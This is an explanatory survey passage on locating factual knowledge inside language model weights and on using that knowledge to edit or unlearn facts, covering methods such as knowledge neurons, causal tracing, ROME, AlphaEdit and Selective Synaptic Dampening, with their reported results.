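In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory that looks up values by their keys (recounted in Niu, Liu and colleagues, *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, 2024). In this view, a neuron's incoming weights are a key that matches certain inputs, and its outgoing weights are the value it then adds to the token's list of numbers. The patterns they found were often shallow, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a".

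If each neuron is a separate entry, a fact might occupy a handful of neurons. Another version treats the activations of all the layer's neurons as a single key, k, which the layer's second matrix, W, turns into the value v = Wk. One matrix can then hold many key-value pairs, each spread over all the layer's neurons, so locating a fact means finding the right layer and key rather than a few weights.

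### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took the first view. They gave the model BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients:

score = ā · ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation, P′ is the slope of P, and ā is the neuron's normal activation. In practice, one raises the activation from zero to ā in 20 steps, averages the slopes and multiplies the average by ā. When the model is almost certain of the answer, the slope at ā is close to zero, but the average also includes the larger slopes between zero and ā.

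The formula varies one neuron and holds the others fixed, so the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the effect of ablating that neuron alone. Like single ablation, it therefore misses redundant neurons.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then discarded those shared by too few rewordings of the same fact. They adjusted the second cutoff until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The resulting average of 4.1, out of 36,864 neurons, therefore depends on the settings and does not show that BERT stores a fact in four neurons. Silencing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Silencing a similar number of neurons chosen by activation alone lowered it by only 1.5 percent. So the score finds neurons that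 affect the answer, but most of the answer's probability remains when they are silenced.

Niu and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammar. In BERT, one neuron had a high score for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". The second neuron appeared for every plural determiner-noun pair they tested. On their measures, grammatical number was localized about as narrowly as facts are.

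Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of which words occur together, which they do not count as knowledge. The edits rarely changed the final choice, and accuracy on four agreement tests fell by at most 5.2 points, from 100 to 94.8 percent. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded 1.7 to 47.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

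### Causal tracing scores activations

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle", the method takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, record the hidden state (the list of numbers) for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the input numbers for "Space Needle", so that the model usually misses the answer.
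3. In the restored run, repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state, and let the later layers continue from there.

The score of a hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

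Causal tracing scores activations, not weights. A hidden state contains everything earlier layers have added, so restoring it may recover the answer only because it identifies the subject as the Space Needle, which lets later layers look up the city. Meng and colleagues tested for this by keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers still worked. This is good evidence that MLPs in the middle layers take part in the lookup, but it does not identify which of their weights store the fact.

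### Writing a fact with ROME

To test the second view of MLP memory, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes the matrix W of one MLP layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" after various short random texts, record the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name, and average them to get k₁.
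2. Find the value. Search by gradient descent for a vector v₁ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. An extra term keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

C records how the layer's activations vary together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k₁ gives exactly v₁. For any other key k, the output changes by

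(v₁ − Wk₁) · (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, C is the identity matrix, k₁ is (1, 0), and a similar tower has the key k₀ = (0.6, 0.8). The second fraction is then 0.6, so 60 percent of the change meant for the Space Needle also applies to the other tower.

The key also depends on the subject, not the question, so a question about the Space Needle's height retrieves the same new vector, and the later layers have to extract the right property from it. *ALOE* (2026) treats what to write and which hidden states should receive it as separate problems, and attributes damage to other facts about the same subject to writing to too many hidden states.

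Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, a set of false statements to insert into the model. The set also includes rewordings, which should get the new answer, and prompts about similar subjects, which should keep the old one. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for all the original prompts and 96.4 percent of the rewordings. For similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Knowledge-neuron edits made the new answer more probable in only 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent with no edit. ROME uses localization to choose a layer and a token, but its update can change every weight in the chosen matrix.

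### Protecting other facts with AlphaEdit

Repeated edits accumulate side effects. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each update to directions that the keys of other facts hardly use:

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01, along which the sampled keys are almost zero.
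3. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, form the projection P = UUᵀ.
4. Find an update of the form ΔP that gives the new keys their new values, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits.

If the eigenvalues of the kept eigenvectors were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero and every sampled key would keep its value. In the two-neuron example, protecting k₀ restricts the update to the direction (0.8, −0.6). Without the penalties, the update multiplies the desired change by the first activation minus 0.75 times the second. This factor is 1 for the Space Needle and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the other tower. But the guarantee covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them, so a third key, (0, 1), which ROME would have left alone, now receives −0.75 times the change.

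After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues obtained these percentages on CounterFact:

| | New answer preferred | Also on rewordings | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, writes many facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit does much better than either, but scores on similar subjects still fall by about 22 points.

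*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main editing scores. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and large numbers of edits also weakened the model's general abilities and refusals. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families. The paper adds that AlphaEdit's guarantee depends on choosing the correct location, because an edit aimed at the wrong token or module protects the wrong directions.

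### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues reported that ROME worked best at the layers and token that causal tracing had highlighted, and took this as confirmation that facts are stored there. They compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the match also holds for individual facts.

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, success at a layer should increase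 with the tracing effect there.

At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failure at the last layer.

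The other editing methods provide a stricter test. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move, at either one layer or five adjacent ones. And they tried to rescue the link by changing the task so that it resembled causal tracing more closely. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
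|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual edit) | Intact | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" likely despite the noise |

Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 points, although much of the variance was still unexplained. Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, which has little practical use but has the same noisy input and aim. It was almost no help in choosing a layer from which to erase a fact, which matters more to anyone who wants to remove knowledge.

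The finding also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, when edit success was measured on reworded prompts, and when facts were localized by zeroing activations. This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact. But the experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, and they compared whole layers, so they did not test scores for individual weights.

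### The defense: tracing answers another question

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing does show where hidden states carry information about a fact during a run, but that an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. These places can differ because each layer adds to the same list of numbers, so a large enough addition in one layer can override what other layers have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also note that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which is a difficulty for this hypothesis because it suggests that where information enters should matter.

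Later work is consistent with the idea that edits override the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Kholmovaia, 2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it, and that using a mask to block the mechanism behind this during editing cut the success rate from 98 to 38 percent. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports that after a successful edit, attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer, even though editors like ROME change MLP weights.

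Under this defense, causal tracing is still useful for studying how information moves. Tracing also correctly drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But the original argument for editing at the traced layers no longer holds, and a successful edit there cannot confirm that the fact was stored there.

Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch but reject the suggestion that understanding how a model works may not help to change it. They think the understanding was too narrow, because it covered MLP weights and neglected the attention heads and later layers that also affect the answer. The experiments on GPT-J don't rule this out.

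### What a successful edit proves

A stricter test compares edits at a chosen location with the best possible edits elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch) applies this test to truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this edit on random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better, which by the usual standard is convincing evidence that they have a special role in truthfulness.

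They then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained on pairs of true and false answers and confined to the same heads. This edit worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers, but it often worked just as well at random heads. The chosen heads had done better in the first comparison because the selection and the fixed vector both used the same activation statistics, so the vector worked poorly at heads where those statistics were noisy.

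Five of 24 randomly picked heads could each, on their own, match training the full set of matrices, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. A successful edit therefore proves that changing that location can alter the behavior, but not that the location is necessary, unique or better than a random one. The experiment tested truthfulness, which is a broad tendency, so it doesn't establish that any 16 heads would work for editing a single fact. The originally selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

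Success on the edited prompt may not mean that the model has adopted the new fact. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit made it send people with a "toothache" to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. The first failure is weak evidence about whether ROME chose the right layer, since Meng and colleagues had already noted that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately and each needs its own edit. The second is more worrying because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing. Related work cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that editing success can also decline when users ask natural questions or the model answers freely.

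### Whether a fact has one location

All of this assumes that a fact has a location. Dai and colleagues built the assumption into their method by keeping only neurons that different wordings share. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested it by finding the neurons for each wording separately. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for at least two wordings, divided by the number found for any. With a fixed cutoff, 42 percent of facts in GPT-2, 55 percent in Llama 2 7B and 77 percent in Llama 3 8B had inconsistent neurons under each of three localization methods. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, only about 3 percent of a fact's neurons were found for more than one wording. Another way of setting the cutoff gave 53, 70 and 70 percent.

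Low overlap could also mean that the scores are noisy, and all three methods are variants of integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore zeroed the weights of the selected neurons in Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for the inconsistent facts. Higher scores are better, except in the last column.

| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
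|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings affected the other wordings too, but did heavy damage elsewhere. The third row uses each neuron's average score over the wordings minus a penalty for variation, which gives a much better compromise. Scores based on several wordings can therefore improve an intervention, although the result was only 0.34 even for the original wording.

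Chen and colleagues propose that attention selects which neurons a question uses. When they weakened strong attention scores, the activations of that question's neurons fell, but those of neurons for other wordings of the question hardly changed. Deleting one route to a fact may therefore leave others intact, and the deleted route would then look redundant to anyone who tests only the original question.

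Researchers still disagree about whether to choose the edit location separately for each fact. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose choosing it adaptively, based on Fisher scores. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, hypothesize that a few fixed layers give nearly the best results for all facts. That would explain why the choice of layer mattered much more than the tracing result for the individual fact in the experiments of Hase and colleagues.

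## Unlearning with importance scores

While model editing replaces one answer with another, unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, the training examples to be removed. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data achieves this, but it usually takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. In experiments, researchers retrain a small model and use it as the standard. An unlearned model should match the retrained one, which may still get some of the forgotten examples right.

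Foster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels a Boeing aircraft a mushroom. A model that recognizes other aircraft is unlikely to make this mistake unless someone has tampered with it, so an attacker can infer from the error what the developer removed. They also test unlearned models with a membership-inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data.

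### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Their method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), shrinks weights in proportion to a ratio of Fisher scores and does no further training:

1. Compute each weight's Fisher score on the full training data, F_D, and store it. The method doesn't need the training data after this.
2. When a deletion request arrives, compute the scores on the forget set, F_f.
3. Select every weight for which F_f is more than α times F_D.
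4. Multiply each selected weight by min(λF_D/F_f, 1), where λ is a second setting.

Foster and colleagues added the last step because pruning treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far above it. At their settings, though, SSD is still close to pruning. For most image tasks they set α to 10 and λ to 1, so a weight with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged, one with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90 percent of its value, and one with a ratio of 50 loses 98 percent. For a set of celebrity faces they set α to 50 and λ to 0.1, which leaves a selected weight with less than 0.2 percent of its value.

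Using the full data in the ratio also limits how much SSD can forget. If the forget set is a share p of the training data, F_D is at least p·F_f, so the ratio F_f/F_D can't exceed 1/p. With α = 10, SSD selects no weights once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data.

The table gives results for a ResNet18 image classifier. CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones. All figures are percentages, and the attack row gives the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies as training data.

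| Forgotten images | Measure | Original | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rocket", a class of CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on them | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 76.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| | Attack | 93.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| "Sea", part of a CIFAR-20 class | Accuracy on them | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| | Attack | 90.8 | 52.1 | 21.8 |
| 100 random images from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on them | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
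| | Accuracy on the rest | 90.7 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| | Attack | 75.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 |

SSD did very well on the rocket class. It changed 1.7 percent of the weights and took about two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining. On "sea" it removed too much, because a model trained without these pictures can still place most of them in the right larger class. The random images are a weak test because the original model is about as close to the retrained one as the SSD model is, so the figures can't distinguish successful unlearning from doing nothing.

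Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD does not guarantee forgetting, that α and λ need tuning, and that repeated unlearning requests will eventually damage the model because nothing repairs it.

### Choosing where a language model may change

Methods for language models more often use a score to decide which weights may change, then change them through further training. Two examples from 2024, WAGLE and MemFlex, compare gradients on the data to forget with gradients on the data to keep.

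WAGLE scores individual weights. It asks how the unlearning loss would respond to removing a weight if the model also had to keep its performance on the retained data. After some approximations, the score is

θ_i g_f,i − (1/γ) g_r,i g_f,i

where g_f is the gradient of the unlearning loss, g_r is the gradient of the retain loss, and γ is a rough stand-in for the curvature of the retain loss. The first term is the SNIP product with its sign kept. The second is a correction that matters most for weights with large gradients on both sets, and a smaller γ gives it more influence. Any gradient-based unlearning method can then train the top-scoring weights while the others stay frozen.

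MemFlex selects larger regions, such as whole weight matrices. A region qualifies if its forget-set gradient is large and points in a different direction from its retain-set gradient. MemFlex compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose a region has two weights, with forget-set gradients of 3 and 1 and retain-set gradients of 1 and 1. The cosine similarity is 4/√20, or about 0.89, so MemFlex would probably not select the region. If the retain-set gradients were 1 and −3, the similarity would be 0 and the region would qualify.

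This rule avoids entangled regions, so it doesn't remove the knowledge stored in them. Its results also depend on how the network is divided, because a matrix can have low overall similarity even when some of its weights matter for both sets.

### Evidence that the location matters

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2025) argues for localized unlearning in image classifiers. Its method, Deletion by Example Localization, builds on research into where networks memorize single examples. The method scores weights by weight times gradient on the forget set and combines the scores within each channel, the group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs. It then fine-tunes only the critical weights on the retained data. The 2024 version also reset these weights before fine-tuning.

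The fine-tuning never uses the forget set, so the score is the only source of information about what to forget. A poor score should therefore do more harm here than in a method that also trains against the forget set. Across several datasets, forget sets and metrics, the method achieved a better trade-off between forgetting and accuracy than earlier ones. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also compared localization strategies, and theirs did better than earlier ones and worked well with several unlearning algorithms. This is evidence for the score as well as the complete method.

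For language models, the best example comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024). They worked with facts such as which of three sports an athlete plays, in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They distinguish two stages of recall. MLPs in earlier layers look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

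To find the lookup layers, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from a layer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they chose the MLPs in that range. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that affect the answer directly, then looked for the MLPs that affect it through those components.

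Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, score components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected these scores to favor the extraction stage. If unlearning disables one extraction route but leaves the looked-up fact in place, a different kind of question may still elicit it.

In the test, the models were trained to forget every basketball player's sport. Every run used the same training objective and differed only in which weights it could change. The lookup, tracing, patching and random sets contained equal numbers of weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, as a check on general ability.

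| Weights that could change | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
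| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The model unlearned with attribution patching never gave the right sport on the original prompt but chose it 77 percent of the time from a list. Restricting training to the lookup layers mostly closed this gap. But much of the contrast comes from how badly the two output-based methods did. Training all the weights did far better than either, and training only the lookup layers improved on that by about 9 points.

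To test relearning, Guo and colleagues changed the recorded sport of 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained the models on the correct answers for half of them and tested the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten answers when causal tracing had selected the weights to update, and about 20 percent when the updates had been made to the lookup layers. But updating all weights, all MLPs or random components was competitive with updating the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no choice of weights led to more than 7 percent relearning, so that test hardly separated the methods.

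Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the lookup layers, causal tracing and training without localization, but reused the causal tracing rate for attribution patching and the random components. With the random components, the model still gave the old answer to 95 percent of the original prompts, so the unlearning had barely taken effect. A different learning rate might have changed that.

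Still, the advantage on multiple-choice questions was consistent across their tasks, which supports using knowledge of the steps a model goes through to choose a location. It gives less support to ordinary importance scores, since the scores based on the final answer failed.

### The same method on differently trained models

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they start from different random values or see the examples in a different order. SSD gives the same result every time it is applied to the same model, so Foster and colleagues ran it only once on each. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) instead trained 75 ResNet-18 models for each dataset, varying only the random seed, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model.

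They also found an error in SSD's published code. Like some software libraries, it takes a shortcut and squares each batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The score then depends on how the examples happen to fall into batches, so SSD is no longer deterministic.

The table shows the typical spread between trained models when the methods removed a whole class. Each figure is a standard deviation in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average variance over ten classes.

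| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, published code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Retraining with random labels | 0.0 | 0.2 |

An 11-point spread is larger than most of the differences between methods that unlearning papers report. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that, with the published code, it would take an average of 494 trained models to narrow the 95 percent interval for accuracy on the other classes to two points. The average is high partly because results vary far more for some classes than for others.

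Correcting the score made forgetting much less reliable. Lanyon and colleagues kept the old value of α, which Foster and colleagues had chosen with the faulty scores, and they say that the corrected version needs its own tuning, so the 21-point spread doesn't prove that accurate Fisher scores are worse. The spread suggests that a fixed cutoff on a ratio of scores can work for one trained model and fail for another. The models themselves don't explain the spread, since retraining them with random labels gave nearly identical results every time.

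Methods that don't use scores have the same problem. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, with only five training seeds, the results of gradient ascent on the forget set covered almost the whole range from failure to success. A comparison on one trained model is therefore weak evidence for any localization method, including the successful ones.

### Weights that hardly move

An unlearning method can also suppress an answer while barely changing the weights that encode it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such weights in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and for some neurons the highest-scoring tokens are clearly related. For example, one vector promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand".

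After a first selection by GPT-4 and by hand, Hong and colleagues added random noise to each candidate vector. They kept it only if the model's answers about the concept changed a lot while other answers stayed similar. This left 285 concept vectors. They then applied various unlearning methods and compared the vectors before and after. For the answers, they used BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the original model's answers. A score of 1 means that nothing changed. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

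| Method | Cosine similarity of the concept vector | Answers about the concept | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Preference optimization, MLP layers only | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT | 0.924 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Damaging only the concept vector | 0.194 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Gradient ascent left the concept vectors almost unchanged and altered unrelated answers nearly as much as the ones it was meant to remove. A second method trains the model away from its original answers and penalizes changes elsewhere. It barely changed the concept vectors, even when it updated only the MLP layers that contain them.

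Damaging the concept vector was far more selective, but it removed only part of the knowledge (the score was 0.53). Hong and colleagues attribute the remaining knowledge to other weights, since the intervention changes less than 0.001 percent of the model. Part of the selectivity comes from how they built the benchmark, which includes only concepts with a vector for which noise had this selective effect.

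A jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model produce what it would normally withhold, can still activate the concept vectors that survive unlearning. For ten concepts in Llama 2, unlearning by gradient difference (raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on other data) reduced the vectors' average activation from 2.50 to 2.14. An automated jailbreak then raised it to 3.51. The same jailbreak raised it by about as much in the original model, from 2.50 to 4.02, so the attack doesn't seem to reverse the unlearning specifically. It strongly activates the concept vectors in both models, which is possible after unlearning because the vectors are still there.

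Damaging the vectors of these ten concepts gave much better protection. Under four handwritten jailbreaks, the score on the target concept was at most 0.05, while the score on other concepts stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Most of the other methods left a score above 0.4 on the target when they kept the other answers this close to the original. In OLMo, MEMIT could do better than damaging one vector, probably because it changes many more vectors and some concepts are spread over several. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) edits features within the weights and reports accuracy on a target concept as low as 7.7 percent, with gains of up to 31 percent in specificity and up to 41 percent in robustness.

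Quantization can also undo small changes to a model's weights. Developers often quantize a model before deployment, which means rounding its weights to a few allowed values so that it takes up less memory. With 4 bits per weight, there are only 16 allowed values. Suppose they are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that after unlearning with a constraint to preserve general performance, language models kept an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits.

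Localization might help here. If an update of a given total length (the square root of the summed squared changes) is spread evenly over 1 percent of the weights instead of all of them, each of those weights moves ten times as far and is more likely to cross a rounding boundary. But a larger step in a badly chosen weight also does more damage, so localized unlearning depends more on the score's accuracy than ordinary unlearning does.

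### Locations that go out of date

*Navigating by Old Maps* points out that if a method locates the important weights before training, those locations may be out of date afterwards. The gradient for one weight depends on all the weights in the network, so the weight's score can change even if the weight doesn't.

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, with values of 1 and 3. The gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the value of the other, so the first weight scores 3 and the second scores 1. If further training on something else moves the first weight to 5, its score stays at 3, but the second weight's score rises to 5 even though that weight hasn't moved. A mask based on the old scores would then let the wrong weight change.

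WAGLE and MemFlex choose the weights before unlearning begins, so their choice can become outdated during unlearning. SSD avoids this within a single request because it changes all the selected weights at once. Over several requests, its choice can also become outdated because it reuses the stored scores for the full data. Foster and colleagues expect these scores to stay accurate for a long time, since each request changes few weights. They argue that outdated scores would only cause SSD to protect some weights that no longer matter.

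Stored importance scores can become outdated after an unlearning request when weights are redundant. Suppose either of two weights is enough to support an ability that the developer wants to keep, so both have low stored scores. If the first request shrinks one of them, the model depends on the other, whose stored score is still low. A later forget set that also uses the ability can give this weight a high ratio of forget-set importance to stored importance, and SSD would shrink it too. Recomputing the scores after each request would prevent this, but it requires the training data that SSD was designed to do without.

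### Separating the score from the update rule

An unlearning method can fail because it selected the wrong weights or because it changed the right ones badly. Telling these apart requires varying the score and the update rule separately. Guo and colleagues kept the objective the same and varied the location, so the poor multiple-choice results after causal tracing are mainly evidence against the location. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training could change the concept vectors but barely did, so the update rule failed and a better score alone would not have fixed it. Quantization also exposes a problem with the size of the update. The instability of SSD is harder to attribute to either the score or the update rule, because the score and the cutoff affect each other.

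In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested what the importance score contributes to SalUn, a widely used unlearning method for image classifiers. SalUn selects the weights with the largest forget-set gradients, then trains them to give random wrong labels to the forgotten class and correct labels to the rest. They kept this training fixed and compared SalUn's selection with randomly selected weights and with training all the weights. The three versions were statistically equivalent in how easily the forgotten class could be recovered from the network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, all three left the class about 52 points more recoverable than retraining did.

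Their explanation is that about 92 percent of the squared forget-set gradient on CIFAR-10 was already in the last layers, so training acted mostly there whichever weights it was allowed to change. They then froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones. Even then, the model stopped naming the forgotten class, but a simple linear classifier could still identify the class from the model's activations. In this setting, the information remains mainly because the training objective rewards wrong labels and doesn't require the activations to change.

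The result is weaker evidence about scores that select a small set of weights. SalUn must have selected about half of the weights, because its selection overlapped so heavily with the top half by Fisher score. A random half of the network shares about half of its weights with any selection of that size, which leaves little room for a good score to make a difference.

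## Tests in models where the storage location is known

Varying the score and the update rule separately doesn't show whether a score found the weights that store the information, because in an ordinary model nobody knows which weights those are. Several research groups have therefore trained new information into weights they chose in advance, then tested scores and unlearning methods using those weights as the known storage location.

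### Why one score cannot check another

Boglioni and colleagues argue that checking one importance score against another is circular, because it measures whether the scores agree, not whether either is right. For example, a developer might test whether integrated gradients, the score behind knowledge neurons, finds the neurons that store a phone number by comparing it with the effect of ablating each neuron. The two scores would agree almost perfectly whether or not they identified the right neurons, because both measure the effect of ablating one neuron at a time.

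Intervening on the high-scoring weights also doesn't show whether they store the knowledge, because the model may need them only to write digits. New methods still begin with a score. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) calls locating knowledge a prerequisite for precise unlearning, and selects layers by their average causal-tracing effect over 1,000 prompts.

If researchers freeze all but a chosen set of weights and then train the model on something new, whatever it learns must be stored in that set.

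### Planted sentences and natural ones

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five scores in this way. They used models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became widely known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 or 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then used each score to select a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer and measured its recall, which is the share of the trained neurons that were selected.

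The simplest method scores a neuron by its activation. Another uses integrated gradients, and a third ablates one neuron at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete instead learn a mask over all neurons at once, to find a small set with which the model can still recite the sentence.

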